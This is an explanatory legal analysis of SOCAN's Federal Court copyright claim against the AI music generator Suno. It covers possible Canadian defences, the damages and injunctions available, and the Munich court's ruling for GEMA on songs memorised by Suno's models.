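Suno's deadline to file a defence depends on when SOCAN served the claim, not on when it filed the claim in court. Under rule 204 of the Government of Canada's *Federal Courts Rules* (1998), a defendant served in the United States also has 30 days, or 40 with notice. If SOCAN served Suno on 2 September, the time ran out by the middle of October. But a plaintiff has 60 days to serve a claim, so service at the end of October would have given Suno until about 10 December. The two sides may also have agreed to extend the deadline. If Suno missed it, SOCAN could ask for default judgment,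 as Heer, Di Giandomenico and colleagues explain in *Copyright Infringement Defences in Canada*. Suno is unlikely to let that happen, since it is already defending several American copyright suits.

For now, Suno's defences under Canadian law are only possibilities. It could deny that its tracks contain a substantial part of the songs, or argue that its users are responsible. If those arguments failed, it would need permission or an exception in the Copyright Act.

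A defence of permission looks unpromising because SOCAN says it has never licensed Suno. Suno has agreements with Warner and BMG, which publish songs as well as release recordings. But a publisher that has assigned its Canadian performing rights to SOCAN generally cannot license them to anyone else.

### Fair dealing and American fair use

In the United States, Suno relies on fair use, which judges can apply to almost any kind of use after weighing four factors. Canada's counterpart, fair dealing, covers only the purposes listed in the Copyright Act. Section 29 lists research, private study, education, parody and satire, and the next two sections add criticism, review and news reporting. Anyone relying on one of those last three purposes must also mention the source and, if the source gives it, the author's name.

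An American ruling that Suno's conduct was fair use would therefore not be a defence in the Federal Court. In *CCH v. Law Society of Upper Canada* (2004), the chief justice of the Supreme Court of Canada cautioned that American copyright decisions may not transfer easily to Canada because the two countries' statutes rest on different concepts.

*CCH* also set out the Canadian test for fair dealing. A defendant must prove that it used the work for a listed purpose and that the use was fair. The court called fair dealing a user's right and told judges not to read it restrictively. It read "research" broadly enough to include a lawyer's work for a paying client. The library won because its staff copied legal materials for other people's research, under a policy that limited how much they would copy.

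Suno's wish to make money would not automatically rule out fair dealing. D'Agostino (2007), in *Healing Fair Dealing*, found that *CCH* had made the Canadian fairness factors more flexible than the American ones. But that flexibility helps only a defendant whose purpose is on the list of permitted purposes, which does not include making songs for people to enjoy.

### The user's purpose and Suno's

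Suno could try to get around the list by relying on its users' purposes instead of its own. The best precedent for this is another case that SOCAN lost, *SOCAN v. Bell Canada* (2012). Online music stores let shoppers stream previews of 30 to 90 seconds, and SOCAN wanted royalties for them. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the previews were fair dealing. Although the stores were trying to sell music, the court looked at the shoppers' purpose, which was to research what to buy. Managing IP's *Victory for fair dealing in Canada* credits the decision with strengthening the exception online.

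By analogy, a songwriter who asks Suno for a country version of "Photograph" to study how the chorus works might be doing research, and Suno might be supplying the means.

A second decision from 2012, *Alberta (Education) v. Access Copyright*, limits this argument. Teachers had photocopied short excerpts for their students, and the Supreme Court treated the teachers and students as sharing a purpose. The court wrote that teachers "have no ulterior motive when providing copies to students", in a passage quoted in Coast Mountain College's *instructor copying*. It distinguished them from suppliers who rely on a customer's research as a defence while pursuing a separate purpose. A judge may consider that separate purpose when deciding whether the dealing was fair.

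The argument has a more basic problem when Suno streams a track from its "Explore" page. The users then include strangers as well as the songwriter who studied "Photograph", and the strangers mostly play the track because they want to hear music. Even a generous reading of "research" is unlikely to cover that, because it would also cover ordinary listening on Spotify.

### A track that replaces the song

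If a judge nevertheless accepted that people were playing the Suno version of "Both Sides Now" for research, the judge would assess fairness using the six factors in *CCH*: the purpose of the dealing, its character, the amount taken, the alternatives to it, the nature of the work, and its effect on the work. Not every factor matters in every case.

Purpose also matters when assessing fairness, because some listed purposes are fairer than others in practice. The court suggested that commercial research may be less fair than research for charity. Suno charges for subscriptions, but some of the lawyers in *CCH* also charged their clients, so this alone would do little to decide whether Suno's use is fair.

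The character of the dealing is a bigger problem for Suno. The court said that distributing many copies widely tends to be unfair, while making a single copy for a specific purpose, and perhaps destroying it afterwards, tends to be fair. A preview in *Bell* disappeared when it finished playing, but Suno's track stays online for anyone to replay. Judges can also consider industry custom, and streaming services ordinarily pay for the songs they stream.

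Coast Mountain College's *fair dealing definition* quotes the Supreme Court's explanation that the amount taken is assessed by comparing the excerpt with "the entire work, not the overall quantity of what is disseminated". Suno therefore could not excuse one copied song by pointing to millions of original outputs, and SOCAN could not make a short excerpt unfair by counting how often people played it. If SOCAN's transcription is right, the track contains essentially all of Mitchell's song. *CCH* accepts that dealing with a whole work can be fair, as with a photograph that a critic could not otherwise discuss, but a listener rarely needs an unauthorised full-length version of a song to research it.

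The alternatives factor may be the most awkward one for Suno, because its own product provides an alternative. Suno can generate a new reflective folk ballad for a user who needs one, and anyone who needs to study "Both Sides Now" can listen to Mitchell. But SOCAN could not simply argue that Suno should have bought a licence, because the court in *CCH* held that the availability of a licence is irrelevant to fairness.

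The nature of the work matters less. The court thought copying an unpublished work could be fairer because it might bring the work to a wider public, but Mitchell's song is already well known.

The last factor is the effect on the original. SOCAN calls Suno's outputs substitutes for the songs they copy. Suno could answer with its play counts: if only 30 people had heard the track, it could not have cost Mitchell much. That would be a reasonable point about a single song, and *CCH* treats market harm as important but not decisive. However, Suno has to prove fairness, and most of the other factors would weigh against it. The court quoted an English judge, Lord Denning, who thought it might be unfair to use extracts "to convey the same information as the author, for a rival purpose". A full-length version of a song offered to the same listeners comes close to that description.

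### Parody, satire and private study

A few tracks might have a better claim. For example, a user might keep the tune of "Life is a Highway" and write new words about being stuck in traffic on Toronto's Highway 401. The track is a parody if it makes fun of Cochrane's cheerful song, but closer to satire if it only uses the song to mock the province's road planners. American courts are warier of satire, but Canada's Parliament added both to the purposes allowed under fair dealing in 2012.

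In *United Airlines v. Cooperstock* (2017), the Federal Court considered Untied.com, a website on which an unhappy passenger imitated the airline's logo and page design. The judge held that a parody must evoke an existing work while differing noticeably from it, and must express humour or mockery. He found that Untied.com was a parody but that its copying was not fair, partly because visitors could mistake the site for the airline's own.

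The traffic song could meet that definition and might be fair, especially if the user published it for free under a title that made the joke obvious. The K-pop "Sk8er Boi" is less likely to qualify. Its new genre and partly translated lyrics make it noticeably different, but if SOCAN's description is complete, nothing in the track mocks Lavigne, her song or anyone else. "Both Sides Now" with its original words fails because it isn't noticeably different from the original.

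Suno would also need evidence of what the user meant to do. Because the model has no humorous intent of its own, the court would look at the prompt, the lyrics and how the user presented the result. It would have to assess the defence separately for each track.

The private study defence fits a different kind of user, such as a singing student who generates a slower version of "Femme Like U" to practise with at home. A track kept private may not infringe the performing right, so the defence would be most useful if SOCAN later sued over reproduction. Once the student publishes the track for strangers to play, private study is not the purpose of the streaming.

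### Non-commercial remixes by users

Section 29.21 of the Act lets individuals use existing works to create new ones and share them without permission. SFU Library's *What is "non-commercial user-generated content"* explains that people call this the "mashup provision" and that Parliament had in mind things like a home video with music playing in the background. The provision could give Suno a defence to part of SOCAN's complaint about remixes and some of the streaming on the "Explore" page.

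The Government of Canada's text sets four conditions. The user's purposes must be solely non-commercial. The user must name the source and its author where reasonable. The user must also have had reasonable grounds to believe the copy they started from was not infringing. The new work must not substantially harm the market for the original, including by substituting for it.

The "Sk8er Boi" remix could plausibly qualify. Its title names Lavigne, and a listener who wants her 2002 recording is unlikely to accept a K-pop version instead. If the user made it for fun from a recording they had bought, they might meet the first three conditions. SOCAN would answer that songwriters can also earn money from translations and new arrangements, and that the section protects any "existing or potential market" for the song.

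The track must also be a new work "in which copyright subsists". Under *CCH*, copyright requires more than a mechanical exercise of skill and judgment. A user who wrote the Korean lyrics has probably met that standard for the words, but a user who only typed "K-pop version" may not have. Suno warns customers in its terms that their tracks may not qualify for copyright.

Section 29.21 might not protect Suno even if it protected the user. It covers the individual who makes the work and allows that person to authorize an "intermediary" to distribute it, but it does not expressly protect the intermediary. Suno could reasonably argue that this permission would be pointless if a website infringed by accepting the upload, and that a commercial website can still host a user's non-commercial work. However, Parliament was describing a service that hosts work somebody else created, and Suno's model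 generates the audio. Suno also owns the tracks that free users make, so it could struggle to argue that it merely distributes their non-commercial work.

The exception would not cover a subscriber who released the remix on Spotify to earn royalties. It would not cover "Both Sides Now" either, because a complete version of the song with the same words and melody can easily substitute for the original.

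Failing to meet one of these conditions does not by itself make a user liable. According to *User Rights*, a guide to Canadian copyright exceptions, the exceptions with detailed conditions work as safe harbours, and a person who falls outside one can still rely on fair dealing. Suno could therefore still argue fair dealing, but that defence has its own difficulties.

### Network and hosting services

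Under section 31.1, as published by the Government of Canada, a company that provides internet or other network services does not infringe copyright "solely by reason of" providing the means to transmit or copy a work. It may keep temporary copies to speed up delivery, as long as it alters the work only for technical reasons, follows the usual automated instructions about such copies and does not interfere with lawful systems for measuring use. A company that provides storage in which "another person" keeps a work is also protected, but only for providing the storage.

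If a user uploads a recording of "Sk8er Boi", Suno could argue that it is only storing the user's file. It could make the same argument about published tracks on the "Explore" page. If that second argument succeeded, it would answer SOCAN's main allegation.

The words "solely", "alone" and "another person" weaken Suno's claim to the exception, because Suno does much more with the tracks than store them. A cloud company that rented servers to Suno could make a much stronger claim.

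Where the hosting exception applies, a host loses it only if it knows that a court has found the person who stored the work to be infringing. SOCAN's list of 150 tracks is only an accusation, so sending it to Suno would not remove the protection. But the exception does not apply to a service that infringes copyright under section 27(2.3), which is aimed at websites that exist mainly to enable piracy.

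Music publishers have long thought the rule too generous. In a joint submission on copyright reform, the publishers' trade association, MPC, and the licensing agency CMRRA, which SOCAN has since bought, asked Parliament to amend the hosting exception and the exception for temporary copies (MPC and CMRRA, 2020). Parliament has not changed either exception since it wrote them in 2012.

### Temporary copies, accidents and misuse

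Section 30.71 allows a temporary copy that is an essential part of a technological process. The copy must exist only to facilitate a use that does not infringe, and can last only as long as the process does. One example is a music player briefly holding a few seconds of a licensed song in memory.

This exception excuses reproductions, so it does not answer SOCAN's present allegations, which concern performances. It could matter if SOCAN added a claim about training. Suno might then argue that its software copied each song briefly to learn from it. It would have to show that it deleted the copies when training ended and that the training was otherwise lawful, which is the point in dispute. Deletion would be harder to show if the model had memorised "Both Sides Now", because a court might see the model itself as a lasting copy.

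Section 30.7 excuses anyone who includes a work in another "incidentally and not deliberately". Suno could argue that no one at the company meant its model to reproduce Mitchell's melody, but the inclusion must also be incidental. A song playing on a café radio during a filmed interview would meet that requirement, but Mitchell's melody is the main element of the track that copies it.

Suno might also accuse SOCAN of misusing its copyright, for example by asking for an order covering songs that nobody says Suno has copied. Singh (2026), in *Misuse of copyright a novel but arguable defence to infringement claims*, reports that the Federal Court declined in June to rule out such a defence. But "arguable" means only that a defendant may try to prove misuse, and suing over a song that someone has allegedly copied is an ordinary use of copyright. A judge who thought SOCAN's proposed order too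 broad could simply narrow it.

### A Canadian exception for text and data mining

Training a model on songs is a form of text and data mining, which is the use of software to find patterns in large collections of material. Some copyright laws have exceptions for such mining. The European Union allows it for any purpose unless the copyright owner has opted out, and Japan allows it unless it would unreasonably harm the owner's interests.

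Canada has no such exception. The federal government consulted the public on the idea in 2023 and 2024, but the Act still lacked one in June 2026. In April 2026, the House of Commons heritage committee recommended that the government instead require developers to get consent before they train on copyrighted works. The recommendation does not change the law.

SOCAN also wants consent to come first. It campaigns for the ART principles (authorization, remuneration and transparency), and its litigation page says that creators were "never given the chance to say no". A mining exception would take away that chance, and would also take away the payment unless Parliament attached a royalty.

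Supporters of an exception answer that training extracts patterns and doesn't deliver songs to an audience. They also argue that no developer can negotiate with every copyright owner on the internet, and that Canadian start-ups will suffer if training is easier elsewhere. The argument about negotiation is weaker for music than for most other material, because collective societies license large repertoires. The Federal Court's ruling in *Clare v. Meta* strengthens the argument about competition. If Canadian law does not apply to training done in the United States, a strict consent rule would mainly bind companies that train in Canada.

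Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, objects to the committee's proposal for a different reason. In *From CCH to ChatGPT*, he argues that a consent rule would override fair dealing by adding a requirement that is not in the Act. He wants the government to let the courts apply existing law, and cites a recent Indian case as evidence that they can.

In that case, the news agency ANI asked the Delhi High Court to stop OpenAI from using its articles while their lawsuit continued. Justice Amit Bansal refused. He accepted that training had involved copying, even if the copies were temporary, but held that it appeared to be fair dealing for research. He drew on *CCH* for the ideas that fair dealing is a user's right and that research can be commercial, but replaced its six factors with three questions: whether OpenAI had used the articles only for training, whether this had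 harmed ANI's legitimate commercial interests, and whether ChatGPT served the public interest. ANI had offered no evidence of lost subscribers or revenue.

The decision shows how a Canadian judge might reason from *CCH* to a ruling in favour of AI training. It was preliminary, though, and Indian decisions don't bind Canadian courts. A judge who applied all six factors might give more weight to the copying of whole works, and a copyright owner with evidence of lost income might do better than ANI did.

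How a developer obtained its training data could matter too. Smart & Biggar (2026), a Canadian law firm, notes that at least one American court has linked fair use to lawful acquisition of the copies. In Canada, the Federal Court declared in 2024 that Parks Canada had dealt fairly with news articles it reached through a subscriber's password. The Federal Court of Appeal set that declaration aside in March 2026 because the publisher had already dropped its copyright claim, and did not decide whether the reasoning on fair dealing was correct. Suno has admitted downloading audio from YouTube with YT-DLP, so it would be in a weaker position than a government department that had paid for its subscription.

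Even an exception for training would not excuse streaming a copied song. The European exception, for instance, covers copying and extracting material, but not communicating it to an audience. Similarly, a pianist may lawfully buy the sheet music for "Both Sides Now", memorise it and practise it, but this does not give them permission to play it at a concert.

In ANI's case against OpenAI, the judge considered ChatGPT's answers separately from its training. He compared the answers with whole articles and found no substantial reproduction. He also thought ChatGPT had probably looked the articles up rather than recalled them from training. Geist observes that courts have generally dismissed claims over outputs because reproduction is hard to prove. If SOCAN's evidence persuades a judge that a Suno track contains Mitchell's melody from beginning to end, the ruling for OpenAI offers Suno little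 help in defending the streaming of that track.

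## What could the court order, and how much money is at stake?

The Federal Court could order Suno to pay SOCAN and to stop streaming copies of songs in SOCAN's repertoire. SOCAN's alternative claim for C$20,000 a song has a serious legal problem, because the Copyright Act restricts what a collective society can recover when someone streams music without paying the society. An order protecting the whole repertoire could affect Suno's business more than any sum SOCAN has named.

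Music Business Worldwide lists what SOCAN wants:

- damages for its losses plus any profits Suno made from the infringement, in an amount the court would set at trial
- alternatively, statutory damages of C$20,000 for each song
- C$10 million in punitive and exemplary damages, which are meant to punish and deter
- a permanent injunction against infringing the named songs
- a wide injunction covering every song SOCAN represents now or comes to represent later

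### C$20,000 a song

If 5,000 people play a Suno copy of "Photograph", nobody can say how many of them would otherwise have played Nickelback's recording. Canada introduced statutory damages because losses like this are hard to prove, according to a government statement in *Punishment, Private Style*. These damages guarantee a minimum award once the owner has proved infringement.

Section 38.1 of the Copyright Act sets statutory damages for commercial infringement at C$500 to C$20,000 per work. A copyright owner can choose them at any time before final judgment, so SOCAN could examine Suno's financial records before deciding.

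One award covers all the infringements of a work in the lawsuit. If Suno's model made three copies of "Life is a Highway" and users played them a million times, SOCAN could still receive no more than C$20,000 for that song. The maximum therefore depends on the 137 songs, not the 150 outputs. SOCAN reserves the right to add songs, which would raise the total:

| Songs in the claim | At C$500 each | At C$20,000 each | Maximum as a share of Suno's annual revenue |
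|---|---|---|---|
| 137 | C$68,500 | C$2.74 million | 0.7% |
| 1,137 | C$568,500 | C$22.74 million | 5% |
| 10,137 | C$5.07 million | C$202.74 million | 49% |

The last column uses Suno's reported annual revenue of US$300 million, or roughly C$417 million. The maximum for the current list is less than three days of that revenue. Adding 10,000 songs would raise the maximum to about half a year's revenue, but SOCAN would have to prove that Suno infringed each one.

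Judges often award much less than the maximum. In *Yelda Haber Ve Görsel Yayincilik A.S. v. GLWiZ Inc* (2025), a broadcaster sought C$44.63 million in the Federal Court from a Canadian streaming service that had shown 2,974 episodes of Turkish television series and a live channel without permission. Justice Aylen awarded C$5.96 million, based on C$2,000 per episode plus C$10,000 for the channel. The judge considered the evidence on licence fees, the service's earnings and conduct, and the need for deterrence. In an earlier case about the same series, another judge had awarded C$10,000 per episode after the defendant did not contest the motion for judgment. At those two rates, SOCAN would receive C$274,000 or C$1.37 million for its 137 songs.

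A judge could also award less than C$500 a song, down to a minimum of C$200, if Suno proved that it did not know it was infringing and had no reasonable grounds to think so. The Federal Court noted that a defendant who continues after receiving a notice of infringement cannot use this reduction.

Another reduction applies when several works are in "a single medium" and even the minimum award would be grossly out of proportion to the infringement. Some judges have treated a website as a single medium. But Justice Aylen did not consider a minimum of C$1.49 million grossly disproportionate for a far smaller company than Suno, so a minimum of C$68,500 is unlikely to qualify for the reduction.

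### The special rule for collective societies

SOCAN probably cannot use the ordinary range of statutory damages for the claim it has filed. Subsections 38.1(4) and (4.1) set a separate rule for collective societies when the infringement is performing music in public or communicating it to the public by telecommunication. A society can choose statutory damages for those acts only if the defendant has failed to pay royalties set by an approved tariff, or by the Copyright Board in an individual case. The award must then be three to ten times the unpaid royalties.

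This rule appears to cover SOCAN's streaming claim. If no approved rate applies to Suno, SOCAN appears to have no right to statutory damages for the streams. If a rate does apply, SOCAN can claim a multiple of the royalties, but not C$20,000 a song. Music Business Worldwide describes C$20,000 as the ceiling for commercial infringement, which is correct for copyright owners generally but not for claims under this rule.

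The rule makes more sense for SOCAN's usual disputes, where multiplying the unpaid fee gives a more proportionate penalty than the ordinary range. Under that range, a bar that played 1,000 songs without a licence would owe at least C$500,000, unless a judge reduced the minimum.

SOCAN could argue that it owns the performing rights and is therefore suing as an ordinary copyright owner. That argument is difficult because the restriction, as worded, applies to any "collective society" and to owners who have authorized one to act for them.

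It could also argue that the restriction should not apply when no tariff exists. That argument would have been stronger under the wording the Government of Canada published in 2012, which limited societies to the multiple where a defendant "has not paid applicable royalties". A society could have argued that this did not cover a use with no applicable royalties, but the current text allows the choice "only if" a rate exists.

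Adding a claim over the reproduction right would be more promising, because subsection (4.1) does not cover copying. If SOCAN proved that it held that right and that Suno had made infringing copies in Canada, the ordinary range could apply to those copies. SOCAN might also argue that authorizing someone else's stream is different from communicating a song, and so falls outside the restriction. A judge might reject that argument because it would let societies avoid the rule by describing their claims differently.

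### Does an approved tariff cover Suno?

No approved tariff clearly covers a service that generates songs and streams them. The closest category is online music services, but the tariff SOCAN (2025) proposed for them would start on 1 January 2027, after the streams described in its claim, and the Copyright Board has not yet approved it. SOCAN's *Proposed Tariff* (2025) marks the changes from an approved tariff for 2007 to 2010, before Suno existed.

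SOCAN's *Notice of Grounds for Proposed Tariff* (2025) describes another proposed tariff, for services that "predominantly transmit user-generated content". Suno might fit that description if a track counts as the user's content, but Suno's own model generates the audio. This tariff would also start in 2027.

SOCAN does not appear to want its standard tariffs to license AI generators. Another of its proposed tariffs, published by the Copyright Board of Canada, expressly does not authorize using its songs for AI training or "the generation of any output" by an AI system. Older tariffs may not have this exclusion, so SOCAN could try to apply one of those tariffs to Suno's streaming.

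This could change before judgment, because the Copyright Board of Canada sometimes approves tariffs years late. In June 2026, it published *SOCAN Tariff 22.A.2* (2026), which sets royalties for online music videos from 2014 to 2018. A late approval covering Suno's kind of service could give SOCAN a royalty to multiply when calculating damages. If SOCAN and Suno could not agree on a rate, either could also ask the Board to set one for Suno alone.

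Even then, a multiple of the royalties might come to less than the C$2.74 million SOCAN wants. Ten times the royalties would reach that amount only if Suno owed C$274,000 in royalties, or C$2,000 for each of the 137 songs. If the royalty were a tenth of a cent per stream, listeners in Canada would have to have played the copies of each song two million times. A royalty based on Suno's total Canadian revenue could produce a very different figure.

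Paying an applicable tariff would make the streams lawful. SOCAN cannot sue for infringement over a use if the user has paid or offered to pay the approved royalties for it. But a user does not have to accept the licence. Parliament chose to make these licences voluntary, as a court explained in a ruling against Access Copyright, a collective society for writers and publishers (discussed in Law360 Canada). A user who declines a licence must avoid infringing or risk a lawsuit.

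If SOCAN argued that an existing tariff covered Suno, it would gain a basis for statutory damages, but Suno could then pay the tariff and continue streaming. The payment would cover only the performing right, so Suno would still need another legal basis for copying songs to train its models.

### SOCAN's losses and Suno's profits

If statutory damages are unavailable, SOCAN can still ask for its actual losses and Suno's profits. Section 35 of the Act allows both, as long as the court does not count the same money twice.

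SOCAN could measure its losses by the royalties it would have earned if people had played the original songs instead. That sum might be small if few people played the copies. SOCAN could also ask for the fee Suno would have paid for a licence. Suno's agreements with music companies might help set a price, although they cover more than public performance in Canada. In the GLWiZ case, the broadcaster's witnesses said a licence would have cost at least US$10,000 per episode, far more than the C$2,000 the judge awarded.

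An award of Suno's profits has no per-song cap, so it could exceed C$2.74 million. SOCAN would have to prove the revenue connected with the infringement, and Suno would then have to prove its costs. That revenue is hard to apportion because customers pay for a subscription, not for a particular song.

If 2% of Suno's revenue comes from Canada, that is about C$8.3 million a year. If a judge attributed 1% of that to copied songs, the infringing revenue would be C$83,000 a year before costs. To reach C$2.74 million in one year, the judge would have to attribute about a third of Canadian revenue to copying, even if Suno had no costs to deduct. That fraction would be lower if the claim covered a longer period or if more of Suno's revenue came from Canada.

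SOCAN could argue that the ability to reproduce famous songs attracts subscribers who also make other music. Suno could answer that most of its customers pay to create something new. *Cinar v. Robinson* gives SOCAN some support because the Supreme Court allowed the trial judge to include profits from the show's soundtrack, which did not itself infringe. But the soundtrack had little value apart from the show, while an original Suno track can have value unconnected to "Both Sides Now".

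Suno might also say that it made no profit after paying for engineers and computing. Its US$5.4 billion valuation would not disprove this, because a valuation reflects what investors expect a company to earn. According to Hemmadi, Suno raised US$400 million in June. That money is investment rather than profit, but it suggests that Suno could pay a substantial award.

Under section 39 of the Copyright Act, a copyright owner can get only an injunction if the defendant had no reason to suspect that the work was protected by copyright. Suno could not plausibly claim this about a song as well known as "Sk8er Boi".

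### What would justify C$10 million in punishment?

Canadian courts award punitive damages only in exceptional cases. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Whiten v. Pilot Insurance* (2002), the conduct must be malicious, oppressive and high-handed, and depart markedly from ordinary standards of decency. The court must also find that other remedies are not enough to punish, deter and denounce the conduct. Judges consider whether the conduct was deliberate, how long it lasted, and whether the defendant knew it was wrong, concealed it or profited from it.

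SOCAN calls the infringement "wilful and knowing". Its chief legal officer, Andrea Kokonis, said that Suno launched in Canada in December 2023 without seeking SOCAN's consent and later discussions did not resolve the dispute, according to Hypebot's *SOCAN sues Suno over alleged copyright infringement*. In the claim, as quoted by Hathout, SOCAN alleges that Suno has known "at all material times" that it needed a licence.

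Suno could have known that it needed a licence to stream Mitchell's song without knowing that its model had reproduced the song. Evidence that it knew of particular copies and kept streaming them would be much stronger than evidence that it launched without a general licence. Suno could cite its guardrails and the unsettled law on AI as signs of good faith, but SOCAN would reply that the requirement to get permission to stream a song is not new.

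The GLWiZ decision shows how hard it is to meet the test for punitive damages. The service had failed to remove some programs after receiving complaints, but the judge refused to award even C$500,000 in punitive damages because the statutory damages were already sufficient punishment. SOCAN's problem with statutory damages could therefore strengthen its request for punitive damages, since a small compensatory award might not deter a company of Suno's size.

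Even so, C$10 million would be an unusually large award. The Supreme Court restored a C$1 million punitive award in *Whiten*, where an insurer had wrongly accused a family of burning down their own house, and set punitive damages at C$500,000 in *Cinar* under Quebec law. Kokonis told Hemmadi that SOCAN wants to signal to AI services that "there are consequences when they use music without permission". A court can consider deterring others, but it must keep the award proportionate to what Suno did.

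### An order covering SOCAN's whole repertoire

If SOCAN proves infringement, the court would probably order Suno not to infringe copyright in the songs at issue again. The order would protect the songs, not just the listed tracks, so Suno could not replace one copy of "Femme Like U" with another.

Section 39.1 lets the court extend an injunction to other works if the plaintiff owns the copyright or holds an interest in it by licence, and shows that the defendant will likely infringe those works unless the court forbids it. The order can include works that the plaintiff did not own, or that did not exist, when it sued. Other copyright owners and licensees can seek this remedy too, though Music Business Worldwide describes it as built for collecting societies.

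Courts have granted such orders for large and changing collections. McKeown describes one that barred retransmitting a television signal and covered additional and future works, although nobody had opposed it. But in the GLWiZ case, the judge refused to protect 68 more programs because the broadcaster had not proved that it held the rights to them. The broadcaster had first wanted to add programs by sending the service a letter, but dropped the idea when the judge questioned whether it was feasible.

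SOCAN would therefore need better evidence than a general statement that it represents almost all music. It could offer its members' assignments, its contracts with foreign societies and a searchable database of songs. A judge who found that evidence incomplete could limit the order to songs SOCAN had identified.

The likelihood of future infringement is harder to assess. Suppose Suno makes seven million outputs a day and streams one copied song to the public for every million outputs. That would be about 2,550 copies a year, so Suno would almost certainly infringe something in SOCAN's repertoire. But if the repertoire contained ten million songs, fewer than one in 3,900 would be copied in a year, and famous songs would probably account for most of the copies. It is therefore much easier for SOCAN to show that some infringement is likely than to show that any particular obscure song is at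 risk.

SOCAN would argue that this uncertainty justifies a broad order, because users choose the prompts and SOCAN cannot predict which song Suno will copy next. If the order covered only 137 songs, it would have to find copies of the others and return to court. Suno would answer that the evidence is out of date, because it is retiring the models that made the listed tracks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* that Suno agreed to this in its November 2025 settlement with Warner. Tests of the v6 models would be better evidence of what Suno is likely to do now.

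Suno's strongest objection is that an order might not make clear what it must do. A bar can comply by turning off the music, and a streaming service can remove a song from its catalogue, but Suno cannot list its future outputs in advance, and people may reasonably disagree about whether one contains a substantial part of an existing song. An order that only prohibited Suno from infringing any SOCAN song would repeat the law without specifying how to follow it, while exposing Suno to fines for contempt of court. In *Carey v. Laiken* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a person can be in contempt only if the order states clearly what they must or must not do.

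A court could reduce that problem by specifying the steps Suno must take. It might require Suno to check each track against melodies and lyrics that SOCAN supplies before publishing it, and to remove a copied track within a day of receiving notice. Since SOCAN is asserting the performing right, Suno could concentrate on public tracks. If users published 1% of its seven million daily outputs, Suno would have 70,000 tracks to screen each day, and a program that flagged 5% of them would leave 3,500 for closer review. Suno could also block doubtful tracks in Canada, keep them private, or obtain a licence.

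These measures would still miss some copies and block some original songs. A judge could allow for these errors by requiring reasonable screening and prompt removal instead of perfect results. Such an order would give SOCAN less protection than it has asked for, but it would be easier to tell whether Suno had obeyed it.

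## What have courts elsewhere decided about Suno?

The fullest ruling on Suno so far came on 31 July 2026, when Germany's Munich Regional Court I (2026) held that the company had infringed copyright in six well-known songs through its training, models and outputs. The main issues in the Danish and American cases still appear to be undecided. The German judgment could help SOCAN explain how a model can contain a song and why Suno is responsible when the model reproduces it. But the court did not decide SOCAN's strongest claim, because GEMA, the German collecting society, did not sue over tracks that users had published on Suno's platform.

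### What GEMA sued over

The songs were "Atemlos durch die Nacht", "Rasputin", "Daddy Cool", "Big in Japan", "Forever Young" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". GEMA based its claims only on the music. SOCAN also relies on matching lyrics, which should make similarity easier to prove.

GEMA's case against Suno was about much more than training, although Music Business Worldwide's account of SOCAN's filing describes it as a lawsuit over training. GEMA sued in January 2025 and did not ask for an order against copying songs for training until that October. By the end, it also objected to the copies inside Suno's models, to Suno offering the generator to the public, and to the outputs themselves. GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* likewise describes a case about training, storage and reproduction. GEMA's case therefore overlaps with SOCAN's more than Music Business Worldwide's account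 suggests.

### How GEMA obtained the outputs

GEMA's staff and lawyers used versions 3.5 and 4 of Suno's model. They entered each song's lyrics, its title and a general style, then repeated the same prompt:

| Song | Style requested | Identical prompts |
|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | Schlager (German pop) | 176 |
| "Big in Japan" | 80s synth pop, male voices | 124 |
| "Daddy Cool" | 70s disco, electronic, soul, funk | 14 |
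| "Forever Young" | 80s synth pop, male voices | 12 |
| "Rasputin" | Late-70s disco | 8 |
| "Mambo No. 5" | Latin pop | 4 |

Suno returns two tracks for each prompt, so these 338 prompts should have produced 676 tracks. GEMA submitted one track per song as evidence. It said that it had picked the clearest examples and that other outputs also copied the songs, but it did not give the court those outputs, so the numbers do not show how often the model copied. Suno may have reproduced "Atemlos" in one of 352 tracks or in dozens.

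Suno accused GEMA of provoking the results with thousands of complicated prompts. The court found that GEMA had entered 3,779 prompts, most of them about songs outside the case. It also held that repeating a prompt does not steer the model, because neither the prompt nor the model changes between attempts.

That is correct, though someone who tries 176 times and keeps the best result will probably find a closer match than someone who tries once. Repeated attempts could make an unlikely coincidence probable for a short phrase, but they make almost no difference for a whole verse. If the chance of matching 40 notes is one in 3^40, as in the earlier example, the chance of a match in 352 attempts is still less than one in ten quadrillion.

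The court also rejected Suno's argument that the lyrics had determined the music, because the same words can be set as a slow ballad or a fast dance song. This reasoning does not depend on German law, so a Canadian judge could apply it to "Both Sides Now".

### Were the tracks similar enough?

The judges played all the songs and outputs in court and studied the sheet music. They refused Suno's request for a court-appointed expert, reasoning that the legal test was what an average listener would recognise and that they were average listeners themselves.

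For "Atemlos", the judges found the same tempo and key and a nearly identical chorus melody. The "Mambo No. 5" output sometimes used a note a semitone lower than the original, which they thought sounded like a singer going slightly flat. "Daddy Cool" was less clear-cut, and the judges relied partly on the way the chorus answers the verse, which the output kept while changing some of the notes.

The German test is whether creative elements of the original are recognisable in the output, and even a small part can be enough if it is original. A Canadian judge would ask whether Suno had taken a substantial part of the writer's skill and judgment. A nearly identical chorus should satisfy both tests, but Suno would have more room in Canada to argue about a track like "Daddy Cool". It would also have a better chance of presenting evidence from its own musicologist.

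### Copies inside the model

The Munich case revealed technical details that Suno had not volunteered elsewhere. Suno's system used both a token model and a diffusion model. Suno said it had taken the six songs in its training data from YouTube between early 2023 and mid-2024.

Suno also told the court that having several versions of a song in its training data strengthens the statistical link between the lyrics and the music. SOCAN could use that statement to show that Suno understands why a prompt containing Mitchell's words might reproduce her melody.

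Suno denied that its models stored any songs, arguing that their parameters could not hold even 1% of the training data. The court considered this irrelevant, since GEMA had to prove only that the models had memorised six songs. The argument is also weak because Suno says it trained on tens of millions of recordings, and storing just 0.1% of ten million recordings would mean storing 10,000.

The court inferred that the model had memorised the songs because they were undisputedly in its training data and simple prompts produced close matches. It noted that Suno had offered no plausible alternative explanation. It held that a memorised song is a copy in law even though the information is spread across the model's parameters, just as an MP3 file is a copy even though it stores compressed data. The copy was in Germany because some of Suno's "edge servers", which are placed close to users to reduce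 delays, held the model there.

Courts disagree on whether AI models store copies of their training data. PPC Land contrasts the Munich ruling with a November 2025 decision in which the High Court of England and Wales found that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, does not store copies of its training images. The two courts considered different models and evidence, so both could be right on the facts. A Canadian judge would probably want to hear from technical experts, whom the Munich court thought unnecessary.

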